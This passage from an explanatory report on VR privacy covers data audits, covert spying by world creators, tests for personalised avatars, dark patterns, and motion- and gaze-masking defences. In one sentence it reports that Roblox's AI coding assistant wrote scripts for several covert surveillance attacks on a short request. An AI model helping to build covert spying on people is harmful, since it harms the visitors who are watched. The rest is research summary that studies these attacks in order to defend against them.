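Reading code can uncover a command that seven minutes of play would not trigger. But it shows only that an application could access the data, not that it sent the data anywhere, and some of the code may never run. Comparing the code with privacy policies can also produce errors. When the researchers checked 20 policies by hand, they found that their software had mistaken other sentences for statements about collection in three of them, which would hide mismatches. On the other hand, they analysed only English policies, so they may have missed disclosures in other languages.

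Yan and colleagues found that a few privacy policies consisted of a single sentence, such as "We will collect your data", which left almost nothing to compare. About nine in ten VR applications in Sony's PlayStation store and HTC's Viveport store had no policy.

### What happens on the server

Neither kind of audit can show what a company does with data after receiving it. The server for a shared virtual place has to receive movement data, so an auditor who sees it leave the headset has found nothing suspicious. The traffic from the headset would look the same whether the server deleted the data a second later or used it to identify people.

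Encryption also protects some companies from scrutiny more than others. Trimananda and colleagues could not decrypt most of the traffic from the platform itself, which has access to the best data. An app developer could also encrypt data a second time before sending it, so that an auditor who removed the first layer still could not read it.

An application could analyse motion data on the headset and send only the results. At 60 snapshots a second and four bytes per number, an hour of head and hand movement takes up about 16 megabytes, while an estimate of the wearer's age fits in one byte. An auditor looking for motion data in what the application sends would find none, even though the operator had received the estimate.

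Checking which permissions an application requests would not reliably reveal hidden collection either, because software can read the headset's motion sensors without asking. According to *When VR Meets BCI*, even web pages open in the headset's browser can do this. Although an audit can prove that an application collects data, it therefore can't rule out hidden collection.

### World creators who watch and listen

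Other users can also collect data in secret, especially world creators, who control how their worlds look, sound and respond to visitors. In *Omniscience for the Masses*, Mengascini, Aurelio and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25 platforms where users can build worlds and examined five closely: VRChat, Roblox, Horizon Worlds, Spatial and Frame. They used only the building tools the platforms offer creators and exploited no software flaws.

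The researchers designed five new attacks. On all five platforms, a creator could watch visitors through walls that looked solid to everyone else, or from a viewpoint away from the creator's own avatar. On three, the creator could watch from a private room through invisible cameras. On VRChat and Roblox, the creator could also listen to conversations from any distance, or silence one person in a conversation and speak in their place.

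They also reproduced five attacks from earlier research, some of which had required a developer's access or considerable technical skill. A creator could recognise returning visitors, record who spent time with whom, collect movement data that might identify people, or trap a visitor to stop them taking part. The fifth attack gradually shifted a visitor's view so that they moved around their real room without realising it. Not every attack worked equally well everywhere, and some needed workarounds. Roblox's own AI coding assistant wrote the scripts for several of the attacks after a short request.

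People tend to treat a closed door in a virtual building as a sign of privacy. They may accept that whoever runs the building could enter, but studies cited by Mengascini and colleagues found that they expect to be able to tell when that happens. On Zoom, for instance, a host who joins a breakout room appears as a participant.

In the tests, nothing on the visitor's screen or in the sound revealed the attacks. The visitors were the researchers' own test accounts, so this is evidence about what the platforms display, not about what unsuspecting people would notice. The one technical trace was a heavier load on the visitor's processor, which rose by about 8% to 10% on average and by 34% to 40% on Frame. But visitors can't know what the load would be in the same world without the attacks.

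### Why platform review missed the attacks

No platform intervened during the experiments, but this was not a full test of their review systems. The researchers kept their worlds private or unlisted to avoid harming real users, so the worlds never went through review for public release.

Even so, review would probably miss such attacks. The published rules mostly concern what people can see in a world. Roblox, for example, asks creators about violence, fear and crude humour. The attacks are also hard to find by scanning code, because they are built from ordinary parts. Someone can use a virtual camera to show a concert on a big screen or to spy on a private room, and the difference may become clear only when people are using the world. To tell the two uses apart, a reviewer would have to know where the camera is, who can see its picture and whether the people it films know about it.

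Warnings to users were no more reliable. Frame asked visitors for consent before giving a creator their email address, but creators could also get the address without this request. Horizon Worlds told creators that visitors would be warned if a world could control their movement, but the researchers never saw that warning.

Roblox told the researchers that the attacks did not count as a security vulnerability under its criteria. Meta replied that the attacks were not a security or privacy issue, because a creator could learn the same information by being near the visitor in the virtual world. The other platforms did not respond.

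Meta's argument has some merit for Horizon Worlds, where the attacks on remote conversations did not work. But Meta overlooks that people can lower their voices or leave when they see someone standing near them, and can't respond this way to an observer they don't know about.

The study did not measure how often real creators do any of this. Frame has since removed general scripting, which blocks some of the attacks, and Spatial has stopped hosting 3D worlds for customers without a business account.

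### Why customers can't see each other's avatars

One version of the see-through wall used a script that checked each visitor's name and hid the wall only from the creator. A shop could use a similar script to show each customer a different assistant, even when two customers stand side by side.

Rosenberg illustrates this with *Privacy Lost*, a short film from 2023. A husband, wife and son sit at one restaurant table wearing AI glasses, and each sees a different-looking waiter. They could discover this by describing the waiter to each other, but they have no reason to. Strangers in a virtual shop would be even less likely to compare what they see. Labelling the waiter as an advertiser would not reveal the difference, because each of them could see the same label beside a different face.

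Customers could record their visits and compare the recordings. But if one customer met a cheerful assistant and another met a disappointed one, the recordings would not show why. The shop might choose expressions at random, or the first customer might have arrived at a busier time.

### Testing with matched accounts

An outside researcher could investigate by creating matched test accounts that differ in only one trait. To find out whether a shop's assistants act disappointed more often with older customers, the researcher could give half the accounts an age of 25 and the other half 65. Everything else would be the same, including the headset model, the purchase history and what the customer says. The researcher would visit the shop with each account at similar times and record the assistant's face, voice, words and prices.

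Amit Datta and colleagues used this method on web adverts in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015). They found that Google showed adverts for a coaching service for high-paid jobs more often to simulated users whose gender they had set to male than to those set to female. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or someone else was responsible.

A single difference between two accounts would not be evidence of personalisation, because a shop that is still learning will try different faces at random. The researcher would need to find a larger difference between the age groups than chance produces between accounts of the same age. If the shop showed the disappointed face to all five older accounts and none of five younger ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if it showed that face in 50% of encounters with older customers and 40% of those with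 younger ones, the formula used earlier for the two shop assistants gives about 385 encounters per age group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The encounters should also come from many different accounts. If the shop adapts to each customer, an account's tenth visit depends on the first nine, so 385 visits by one account would provide much less evidence than one visit by each of 385 accounts. The researcher would have to decide beforehand which features to compare, because an avatar has so many that a few would probably differ by chance.

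Headsets also make this testing harder. If the shop estimates age from movement, typing a different date of birth may change nothing. The researcher would have to recruit people of different ages or feed recorded movements into the test accounts. But the recruits would differ in more than age, and the platform might recognise the recorded movements as artificial and treat those accounts differently.

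Comparing accounts that differ only in age would also miss an avatar that exploits a more personal weakness. To test for this, the researcher could give the accounts different histories. One group would always buy when the assistant looked disappointed, and the other would buy equally often but only when it looked cheerful. If the shop later showed more disappointed faces to the first group, that would be good evidence that it was learning what worked on each customer.

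Even this result would not prove that the shop was manipulating people, since a helpful virtual tutor could adapt in the same way. The researcher would also need evidence about what the software was rewarding and whether customers later regretted their purchases. That evidence would have to come from real customers or the company's records, because test accounts can't show whether customers regret what they bought.

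### Which deceptive tactics have appeared

Deceptive designs, which researchers also call dark patterns, are interfaces that lead people into choices they would not otherwise make. One example is a countdown timer for a sale that never ends. Most writing about dark patterns in XR concerns hypothetical tactics.

In *Deceived by Immersion*, Hadan, Choong and colleagues (2024) found only 13 papers on the subject and classed one of them as empirical. Five were short workshop papers that made an argument. In one imagined case, a company turns a couple's wedding video into a VR scene for free and replaces the champagne with a sponsor's brand. The couple later remember enjoying that brand at their wedding and buy it for a party. In another scenario, from work on XR advertising, a fake relative gives someone financial advice in a VR chat. The review's search ended in 2022, so it does not cover newer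 experiments.

For *Computer-based Deceptive Game Design in Commercial Virtual Reality Games*, Hadan, Zhang-Kennedy and Nacke (2024) drew up a checklist of 71 deceptive tactics to see which ones games already use. One of them played two VR games and kept a diary, recording 15 tactics in 18 hours of *Beat Saber* and five in eight hours of the puzzle adventure *Moss: Book II*. By comparison, the team had identified 17 in *Overwatch 2*, an ordinary computer game.

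Most of the tactics in the VR games were familiar from other games. They included bundles that hide the price of each item, competition between players, and cute characters that win players' trust. In *Beat Saber*, she also recorded a tactic that leads people to share personal data by making it seem necessary. Neither game had tactics from the checklist's "distortion" category. These are one person's judgements about two games, and another player might have classified some of the tactics as ordinary marketing. A diary from a single account also can't show whether a game treats other players differently.

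Experiments have shown that some visible tactics affect people. In a small test described in *The Dark Side of Augmented Reality* (2023), strong lights and objects blocking the display made people move and play for longer, and vibrations could make them miss notifications.

Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios*, showed 74 people 13 videos that simulated a city walk through mixed-reality glasses. All four types of tactic they tested made people less comfortable, more resistant and less willing to use such glasses. Participants watched online without headsets, so the experiment measured their opinions of the tactics, not whether the tactics would work on them. The result suggests that a company has a commercial reason to hide its tactics, since people dislike the ones they can see.

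### How often people notice

The best recent evidence on whether people notice hidden influence comes from *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told 26 people they were testing helpful applications on an Apple Vision Pro, which shows the real room with virtual objects added. Each application secretly altered what people saw.

| Hidden change | People affected, out of 26 | What people noticed |
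|---|---|---|
| Fake toy blocks that started an advert when touched | 22 mistook at least one for a real block | 19 eventually worked out what started the adverts |
| Virtual flowers over a waste bin | 22 gave up on the task that needed the bin | 11 could tell that the flowers were virtual |
| Virtual logos on two identical T-shirts | 22 let the logos influence their choice | Many could tell that the logos were virtual |
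| Virtual obstacles on a walking route | 23 walked around at least one | 20 of the 23 knew that the obstacles were virtual |

Noticing that something was virtual often did not protect people. Some walked around a virtual box in case it was hiding something real. Others recognised that the flowers were fake but assumed the whole flowerpot was too, so they never looked for the bin underneath.

No participant's first explanation for the strange events was an attack. Seven people blamed a bug for the adverts, and seven correctly thought the adverts were part of the experiment. People in a university study have good reason to assume that nobody is trying to harm them, and they might be more suspicious of a shop.

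Wang and colleagues conclude that the most successful attacks were also the hardest to detect, but their data barely support this. Success rates were nearly the same, at 22 or 23 of 26 people for most changes, and almost everyone who avoided the obstacles knew they were virtual. The experiment also had no group that used the applications without the hidden changes, which matters most for the T-shirts. The logos were the main visible difference between two otherwise identical products, so people naturally used them to choose.

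Other experiments found that people rarely notice hidden changes. In *Inception Attacks* (2024), software secretly took over people's VR sessions by imitating the applications they thought they were using. It deceived 26 of 27 participants, some of whom used VR every day. Even after the researchers explained the attack, half the participants could not name anything unusual. The rest remembered small glitches, which they had blamed on ordinary performance problems. Wang and colleagues also cite SwitchAR, an experiment in which software replaced a headset's live view of the room with a digital reconstruction and none of the 20 participants noticed without prompting.

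People are also poor at noticing collection, as the escape-room players were when asked what the game had measured.

None of these experiments tested an avatar that adapted to the user's profile, but such adaptation would probably be harder to notice than a glitch or a misplaced box, which at least gives people something to question. A virtual shop assistant who looks disappointed is behaving as real shop assistants sometimes do. To detect the influence, the customer would have to find out why the software produced that expression.

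### Who could detect each practice

Users, researchers, platforms and regulators see different evidence, so each could detect different practices. In the table, "regulator" means a regulator with access to the company's logs.

| Practice | User | Outside researcher | Platform | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An application sends data it has not disclosed | Unlikely | Often, by decrypting traffic | Yes, if it inspects applications | Yes, if the logs cover transfers |
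| A server infers traits from movement | No | Rarely | Only if it runs the server or can inspect it | Yes, if the company stored the inferences |
| A world creator spies on visitors | Unlikely | Sometimes, by studying how the world behaves | Yes, if it examines scripts as well as visible content | Yes, with the scripts and activity records |
| An avatar adapts to a customer's profile | Unlikely | Yes, with enough matched accounts | Yes, if it runs the avatar | Yes, if the logs record versions and profiles |
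| A game uses a visible sales tactic | Often | Yes, by playing | Yes | Yes |

The platform is usually best placed to detect these practices, but it may have little reason to look if it earns money from the avatar or depends on world creators to attract users. A regulator has no such conflict of interest, but it can examine only what the company has recorded.

To investigate a personalised avatar, a regulator would need to know which versions were available, which one each customer saw, what data the software used to choose it and what response the software was optimised to produce. The company's own experiments would be especially useful. If it had randomly shown different faces to 100,000 customers, the regulator could learn far more about the effect of those faces from the results than from a few hundred test accounts. The law determines whether a company has to keep or disclose such records.

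Keeping detailed logs would create a new privacy risk, because a full record of what the software sensed could identify people. Rosenberg's proposal that platforms stop storing records of people's behaviour would reduce that risk but could leave a regulator without the evidence it needs. A possible compromise is to record which version of the avatar the software showed, the categories of data used to choose it and the goal of that choice, but not the raw movements. A regulator could then check whether older customers met disappointed-looking assistants more often, without receiving recordings of how they moved.

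## Protecting people by altering movement and gaze data

A regulator's logs can reveal misuse only after a company has collected the data. Researchers have also tried to make movement and gaze data less revealing by altering it before companies and other people receive it. This is hard because applications need much of the same information to work.

### Where protection can act

A defence can act before the sensors record a movement, on the live data stream, or on stored recordings, and this determines which attackers it can stop. Ibragimov and colleagues found 50 papers on such defences.

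| Where it acts | Example | Stops the headset maker | Stops applications and other users during play | Stops people who obtain recordings later | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sensing | Shoes that change how someone walks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Live stream | Software that changes the wearer's apparent height | No | Yes | Yes | 27 |
| Stored recordings | Smoothing a recording before publishing it | No | No | Yes | 20 |

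The headset maker can read the original measurements before any software alters them, so protection against the maker has to happen before sensing. For example, someone can wear shoes that change their walk, so the sensors never record their usual one, but they may find this tiring or uncomfortable. Covering an eye-tracking sensor also disables or degrades any feature that depends on it.

Software that alters live movement and gaze data has to work almost instantly, because even slight delays in VR can make people feel sick. An attacker, however, can spend hours analysing a recording of the same data. Software that alters stored recordings can run heavier calculations, but it can't protect anyone from a company that has already received the original.

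### A false body for each session

Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song (2023), in *Going Incognito in the Metaverse*, present MetaGuard, which they compare to a web browser's incognito mode. It replaces the wearer's body measurements in the live data stream with slightly false ones, using a new set for each session.

When someone switches MetaGuard on, it takes a snapshot of the headset, controllers and play area, and estimates the person's height, arm lengths, eye spacing and room size. It creates a false version of each measurement by adding a random error, then deletes the real ones. From then on, it adjusts the movements in every frame to fit the false measurements.

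To disguise a user's height, MetaGuard multiplies the headset's position above the floor by the false height divided by the real height. If someone 1.70 metres tall gets a false height of 1.80 metres, the headset appears at 1.80 metres when they stand and at 0.90 metres when they crouch to 0.85 metres. Adding 10 centimetres to every position would be less safe, because if the person lay on the floor, the headset would appear to float 10 centimetres above it, and an attacker could work out the error. MetaGuard alters arm span similarly, with an error that is largest when the arms are fully stretched and disappears when the hands touch.

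MetaGuard keeps the false measurements the same throughout a session. If it drew a new height for every frame, an attacker could average thousands of them and get close to the real one. An attacker who can link many sessions through a username or internet address could do the same with the heights from those sessions. Users can therefore choose to keep the same false measurements permanently, which hides their real ones but makes their sessions easy to link.

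For a trait with two values, such as handedness, MetaGuard uses randomised response. In the simplest form of this method, the software flips a coin and reports the true value if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the software flips again and reports a value based only on the second flip. The reported value is true 75% of the time, so an observer learns something but can't be sure about anyone. When the reported handedness is false, MetaGuard shows the avatar in mirror image.

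### How much noise is enough

MetaGuard sets the size of its errors using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a released value can reveal about the true one. Let *M* be a procedure that takes a true height and releases a randomised one. It meets the limit if, for any two true heights *x* and *x*′ and any set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*ᵋ × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*]

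Pr means the probability that the released height falls in *S*, *e* is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter, with smaller values giving more privacy. When ε is 1, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely for one height as for another, so a released height of 1.75 metres is weak evidence of whether someone is tall or short. When ε is 5, a result can be up to 148 times as likely for one height as for another.

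MetaGuard draws its errors from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are more likely than large ones. The likelihood of an error is proportional to *e* raised to the power of −|error| / *b*, where *b* is the noise scale and also the average size of an error. Two people's heights can differ by at most the whole range of possible heights, which changes the likelihood of a result by a factor of at most *e* to the power of range / *b*. To keep this factor within the limit, the noise scale has to be:

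*b* = range / ε

For a 0.6-metre range of heights, the noise scale is 0.6 metres when ε is 1 and 0.12 metres when ε is 5. MetaGuard uses a narrower range, from 1.496 to 1.826 metres, which gives scales of 0.33 and 0.066 metres for the same values of ε. It treats anyone outside this range as if their height were at the nearest limit.

Errors this large can produce absurd results, such as an adult 40 centimetres tall, so MetaGuard redraws the error until the false height falls within the range. When ε is 1, someone in the middle of the range keeps about 39% of their draws, while someone at either end keeps about 32%. Redrawing therefore raises the remaining probabilities by different amounts for different people, which the original formula did not account for. A designer has to recalculate the distribution for each true height and, in some cases, use a larger noise scale. MetaGuard's scale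 is large enough because it already allows for the biggest possible difference in height, and people at the two ends of the range lose equal shares of their draws.

The guarantee weakens as MetaGuard releases more measurements, because their parameters add up. At the strictest setting, the parameters for height, eye spacing, voice pitch, squat depth, arm span, arm ratio, room size and handedness total about 4.9. At the weakest setting they total about 31, so some combinations of results could be trillions of times as likely for one person as for another. The mathematical guarantee then provides almost no protection for the person as a whole, though the noise may still hinder real attackers.

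Nair and colleagues tested MetaGuard by passing recordings from three earlier experiments through it and repeating the attacks. Identification accuracy fell by as much as 96%. Squat depth was the hardest measurement to hide without spoiling the experience.

### What the distortion does to play

Those tests used old recordings, so nobody played with MetaGuard running. A player with slightly lengthened virtual arms would hit nearby blocks almost as usual but overshoot distant ones, because the error grows with reach. At the medium setting, arm span changes by an average of 4.5 centimetres. The researchers expect people to adapt to this, citing evidence that VR users can learn to control unfamiliar bodies. But if players adapt by moving differently, MetaGuard may protect them less well than it did in the tests.

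The researchers chose the settings by trying three applications themselves, with one novice and one expert. They suggest the strongest setting for social applications such as VRChat, where an error of a few centimetres hardly affects a conversation, and the weakest for competitive games such as *Beat Saber*. Players can also switch off protection for one measurement, such as arm span, and keep the rest. Mirroring has a more obvious drawback, since all text appears backwards unless the software corrects it.

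### Changing the person but keeping the action

MetaGuard hides only the measurements its designers chose. It leaves hand rotation unchanged, which can be enough to identify a frequent player. Nair and colleagues developed deep motion masking in 2023 to alter every channel of head and hand data together. They compare it to a voice changer that keeps the words but disguises the speaker.

They trained it on *Beat Saber* recordings from BOXRR-23, a public collection of more than 3.5 million VR recordings from nearly 100,000 people. One neural network learned to tell whether two 30-second recordings came from the same level of the game, regardless of who was playing. It was right 99.4% of the time on new recordings. Another learned to tell whether two recordings came from the same player, regardless of the level, and was right 92.8% of the time.

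The researchers used both networks to train an anonymiser, which takes a player's movements and 32 random numbers and produces altered movements. Training rewarded the anonymiser when the action network detected the same action in the altered movements as in the originals. It also rewarded the anonymiser for making one player look like different people when the random numbers changed, and like the same person when they did not. The software draws new random numbers for each session, so a player keeps one false identity throughout a session and gets another in the next.

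The anonymiser also makes the movements jittery, so another network smooths them. This network never receives the random numbers or the original movements, so it can't restore the player's identity. The whole process adds less than a millisecond of delay.

To find out whether people notice the masking, the researchers showed 182 people, most of them expert players, sets of four *Beat Saber* recordings and asked which one, if any, had been altered. Participants picked the masked recordings only slightly more often than an unaltered control recording, which they picked 18% of the time. They picked recordings altered with MetaGuard nearly three times as often as the masked ones. Software, however, could distinguish masked from natural movement almost every time, so a platform could probably detect users who were masking their movements and refuse to serve them.

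Masking also interferes more with playing a game than with watching a recording of it. In a simulation of 1,000 recordings, masking shifted the point where the sabre cut a block by an average of 6.5 centimetres and changed the score by 0.7%. The researchers say errors of this size may be intolerable in remote medicine or competitive gaming. They trained the system only on *Beat Saber* because they lacked enough data from other applications, so its performance in a virtual café is unknown.

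Masking would also do little to stop a shop from responding to a customer's behaviour during a single visit. Masking is designed to preserve actions, so the shop could still detect a customer hesitating in front of a jacket and make its assistant look disappointed, without knowing who the customer was.

### Attackers who know about the protection

An oblivious attacker trains identification software on ordinary recordings and then uses it on protected ones. An adaptive attacker knows which protection is in use and trains on protected recordings too. Nair and colleagues tested both attacks on 1,000 players, using ten recordings of each player for training and ten for testing. The table gives the accuracy of their best identification network.

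| Recordings | Oblivious attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| MetaGuard | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| Deep motion masking | 3.7% | 0.1% |

MetaGuard made almost no difference against the adaptive attacker. The network learned to ignore the measurements that MetaGuard had changed and identified players from the rest of their movement. Adaptive training also raised the accuracy of two older identification methods, from 57.4% to 79.5% and from 67.0% to 84.3%. MetaGuard's mathematical guarantee still held for height and arm span, but it did not cover the other movement data.

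Deep motion masking did much better, since 0.1% is no better than guessing among 1,000 people. Oddly, the attacker with more knowledge did worse. The researchers think the masking was especially good at deceiving this type of network because they had trained it with a similar one. The adaptive attacker had probably learned each player's false identity from the training session, and that identity was useless once the player had a new one.

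Deep motion masking has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, so a stronger attacker than those tested might succeed. None of the tested attackers trained on several masked sessions of the same player, because the researchers assumed that nobody could link such sessions. But someone with an old unprotected recording of a player could mask it many times, with different random numbers each time, and train a network to find whatever stayed the same.

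Most defences have not been tested against adaptive attackers. Of the 50 defence papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 26 tested only oblivious attackers, 11 tested only adaptive ones and five tested both. If a paper tested only oblivious attackers, its results may not hold once an attacker studies the protection. The experiments had between four and 56,082 participants, with a median of 61, and only 18 of the papers shared their data or code.

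The papers also concentrate on identity. Forty-two are about preventing recognition, eight are about protecting behaviour, intentions or preferences, and only one is about protecting mental or emotional states. A defence against recognition might also hide some of these, but there is little evidence on whether it does.

### Protecting gaze

Gaze data is harder to alter without the user noticing, because some applications let people select things by looking at them. An error of 1.5 degrees moves the point of gaze by 2.6 centimetres on an object a metre away, enough to select the wrong key on a small virtual keyboard. The same error may hardly matter if the headset uses gaze only to choose which part of the picture to draw in detail.

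Researchers often use three simple methods, which also work on head and hand movements.

| Method | What it does | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Adds a separate random error to each reading | The gaze point jitters |
| Smoothing | Replaces each reading with the average of the latest few | The gaze point lags behind the eye |
| Temporal downsampling | Repeats one reading for several frames | The gaze point freezes, then jumps |

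Smoothing adds lag. Averaging the latest ten readings delays the data by an average of 4.5 readings, or 50 milliseconds at 90 readings a second.

*Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (Steil and Huang, 2018) describes an early experiment that added noise to data on 20 people's eye movements while reading. The noise prevented software from recognising the readers or inferring their gender, but software could still tell what type of document they were reading. This is useful if an application needs only the document type. However, what someone reads may be the very thing they want to keep private, and the method did not hide the document type.

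In *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data*, David-John, Hosfelt and colleagues (2021) reduced identification rates from as much as 85% to as low as 30%, while keeping the error in predicting where people would look below 1.5 degrees. In *Privacy-Preserving Gaze Data Streaming in Immersive Interactive Virtual Reality* (Wilson, Ibragimov and colleagues, 2024), 18 people used live gaze protection in VR. Strengthening the protection harmed usability more with random noise than with smoothing. A designer who has to hide more of the signal might therefore do better to accept some lag from smoothing than more jitter from noise. With either method, an attacker may still be able to switch to an unprotected signal such as head movement.

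### What people will accept

Few researchers ask people what it is like to use these protections. According to Ibragimov and colleagues, only 10 of the 30 papers on protections applied before sensing or to the live stream included a user study. Many of the others measured how much the altered movements differed from the originals and assumed that a smaller difference meant a better experience.

*Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (Ibragimov and Ragan, 2026) tested this assumption in September 2026. The study randomly assigned 286 people to random noise, smoothing or temporal downsampling. Each person watched five protected *Beat Saber* recordings, with movements that differed from the originals by an average of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 11 centimetres, and rated how willing they would be to use the protection.

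Distance explained only 0.8% of the variation in each person's willingness. People's ratings of the recording's precision, timing and privacy risk, together with their trust in the protection, explained 37.5%, and trust had the strongest link with willingness.

The gap is large, but the comparison favours the ratings because people gave all of them in the same questionnaire. Someone who has just said they would feel confident relying on a system is likely to say they would use it. The participants were also mostly young computer science students watching another person's game. They did not have to aim with a hand that jittered or lagged, and 11 centimetres might matter much more to someone who did.

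Experienced VR users were less willing than novices to accept protection, perhaps because they notice unnatural movement more easily. People who had used privacy protections before were more willing. Ibragimov and Ragan suggest that a public ranking could use the original recording to check a player's score, then let the player preview several protected versions and choose one to publish. Previews would help players judge how their performance looks, but not how well the protection works, because players can't see that their hand rotation still identifies them. Their trust in a protection is therefore not evidence that it is safe.

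### Sending less data

A platform could also withhold some of the data instead of distorting it. Researchers have suggested sending only rotation, or only speed, in place of position. Nair and colleagues report that these methods reduced identification by 75% and 57% in the original experiments, but they expect both to fail against better software. Speed is the change in position from one moment to the next, so an attacker can add up the changes and reconstruct the path.

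A headset could also process data itself and send the application only events. For example, a virtual shop might receive the customer's selection of a jacket, but not the eye movements that led up to it. This would remove much of the information that identifies people. But the choice of events matters more than where the processing happens, because if the headset also reported that the customer had looked at the jacket for six seconds, the shop would have a useful clue about what to sell them.

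A headset can also send the server different data from what its own display uses. In *Priv360* (Mirzakhani and Carlsson, 2026), the headset adds noise to the head position it sends while the wearer watches a 360-degree video, but leaves the wearer's own view unchanged. This suits video because the server only has to choose which part of the picture to send, but in a shared game, the server and the other players need the real position of the wearer's hands.

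### Secure hardware

Some tasks need precise data and more computing power than a headset has. These could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to stop even the computer's owner from reading the data inside it. Nair and colleagues suggest sending masked movements to other people's screens and using a separate channel, possibly with secure hardware, for calculations that need the precise movements.

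Meta is adopting this kind of hardware for its AI glasses, which are too small to do all their own processing. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* that the glasses check the remote computer's hardware and software against a public record before sending anything, and refuse to connect if the check fails. The data is encrypted in transit, and Meta can store it only in a form that requires the user's key to unlock. The system handles tasks such as transcribing speech and recalling past conversations, but does not cover the movement data from Meta's VR headsets.

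Secure hardware can also have flaws. Before Meta launched a similar system for WhatsApp messages, an audit found several vulnerabilities that compromised its privacy, which Meta has since fixed, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Even a flawless system would only control who can read the data. If the approved software inside it estimated a customer's mood and chose the face most likely to sell a jacket, the hardware would protect that calculation like any other. Users would also need to know what the software does with their data.

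### What headsets offer now

No consumer headset appears to include movement masking. Ibragimov and Ragan describe such protections as an emerging research technology that is not yet widely deployed. The closest protection on the market is restricted access to other signals. Apple, for example, does not give applications raw gaze data.

MetaGuard's code is public, and people can add it to many PC VR games because they can modify those programs themselves. Mobile apps do not allow this, so the many people who use a headset without a PC would probably depend on the headset's maker to offer something similar. Building the protection into the headset's software would also hide the real measurements from applications, which MetaGuard cannot do as an add-on.

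Nair and colleagues argue that headset makers have little incentive to offer data masking. Some have sold headsets at a loss, presumably hoping to earn the money back through software and advertising, and masking could make the data less valuable to them.

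## Consent and the law

Because headset makers offer so little technical protection, VR users depend mostly on their right to refuse data collection and on legal limits on what companies do with the data. Both are weak, because users often can't refuse in practice and lawmakers wrote most biometric privacy rules to control how companies identify people rather than how they influence them.

### Why consent works badly in a headset

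Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information. Headsets make this difficult. Users can't refuse head tracking because the display doesn't work without it, and eye tracking is becoming unavoidable in some uses too. According to UploadVR, Valve's Steam Frame always uses eye tracking when streaming a game from a PC.

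People also can't foresee what their data will reveal. The *Beat Saber* players who published recordings to prove their scores could not have known that software might identify them or estimate their age from the recordings, because nobody had yet done the research.

Users also provide some of the data involuntarily. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, people's eyes dart to places they can't consciously recall, so they can hardly decide which glances to share.

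Consent is hard to take back. An adult can't change their height or arm length the way they could change a leaked password. When a user withdraws consent, a company can delete its own copy of a recording, but this doesn't remove copies that other people have already made.

### What people know and accept

In *Privacy in Immersive Extended Reality* (2024), Hilda Hadan and colleagues surveyed 464 XR users about 18 situations in which a device collected data. Users' concern depended on the type of data and how sensitive they thought it was. But many did not realise how much the sensors could detect, including involuntary bodily signs of emotion, and this limited what they did to protect themselves.

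People's willingness to share also depends on who receives the data. Before developing their noise method for gaze data, Steil and Huang's team surveyed 124 people. Respondents were generally willing to share gaze data with a government health agency or for research, but much less willing to share it with companies or with services that could infer their gender, race or sexual preferences. A single "allow" button for all later uses would not let people make these distinctions.

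Longer explanations would not necessarily help, because few people read them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network. Of these students, 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. The network was an ordinary website, but there is little reason to expect people to read more carefully when they are waiting to start a VR game.

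Parents have to make these choices for their children. In a 2024 interview study by Jiaxun Cao and colleagues, 20 parents whose children used VR at home generally knew little about its privacy risks, partly because they thought the technology was still at an early stage. Few used parental controls, and most relied on talking to their children. The sample is too small to show how common these attitudes are.

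### What headset makers allow

Apple, Google and Meta restrict access to eye, face and hand data in different ways. The table covers access by third-party apps. Android XR is Google's operating system for headsets such as Samsung's Galaxy XR.

| Signal | Meta Quest | Apple Vision Pro | Android XR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Quest Pro only. Apps with permission receive the estimated direction | Apps and websites do not receive it | Separate permissions for rough and precise tracking |
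| Face | Quest Pro only. Apps with permission receive the strength of generic expressions | Other people on a call see an animated likeness | Permission needed |
| Hands | Apps that support hand tracking receive estimated size and position | Apps with permission receive approximate size, shape and movement | Permission needed |

Apple has the strictest rule on gaze. According to its *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), Apple does not receive the wearer's eye input, and the measurements from the initial eye and hand setup never leave the device. Apple's stated reason, quoted in Apple Must's *Apple explains how it protects privacy in Vision Pro*, is that "where you look can reveal what you are thinking", for example by showing which link you almost clicked.

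Google considers each of these signals sensitive enough that an app must ask the user for permission while it is running, according to Android Developers' *Understand permissions for XR*. The guide lists no permission for head position. Skarredghost (2025) reports that an app that asks for the front-facing camera gets a video of the user's avatar, animated from head, hand, eye and face tracking. Software could in principle analyse the avatar's expressions in that video, much as researchers worked out what people had typed from the eye movements of their Apple Personas.

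Under Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), apps never receive the calibration data that corrects the gaze estimate for each wearer. This limit is useful because eye anatomy measured during calibration may identify people better than gaze direction does. Under Meta's *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice* (2025), the camera images stay on the headset. But Meta warns in both notices that it does not control how outside apps use, store or share the data they receive.

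Meta relies on a contract to limit what developers do with users' tracking data. Its *Developer Data Use Policy* (2026) covers headset position and hand, face and gaze data. Developers may not sell these data, use them for advertising or use them to identify people, and the policy specifically mentions recognising people by their gait. Developers certify once a year that they comply, and Meta may audit them.

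These rules might still not prevent a shop from using an adaptive assistant. They allow a developer to use the data to "provide or improve the experience", and a shop could argue that a more responsive assistant improves it. The policy also excludes personal data that developers collect independently, including users' "inputs" through the headset, so it might not cover a record that a customer put a jacket back. An annual review also can't easily uncover what a developer's server does with movement data it needs to receive anyway.

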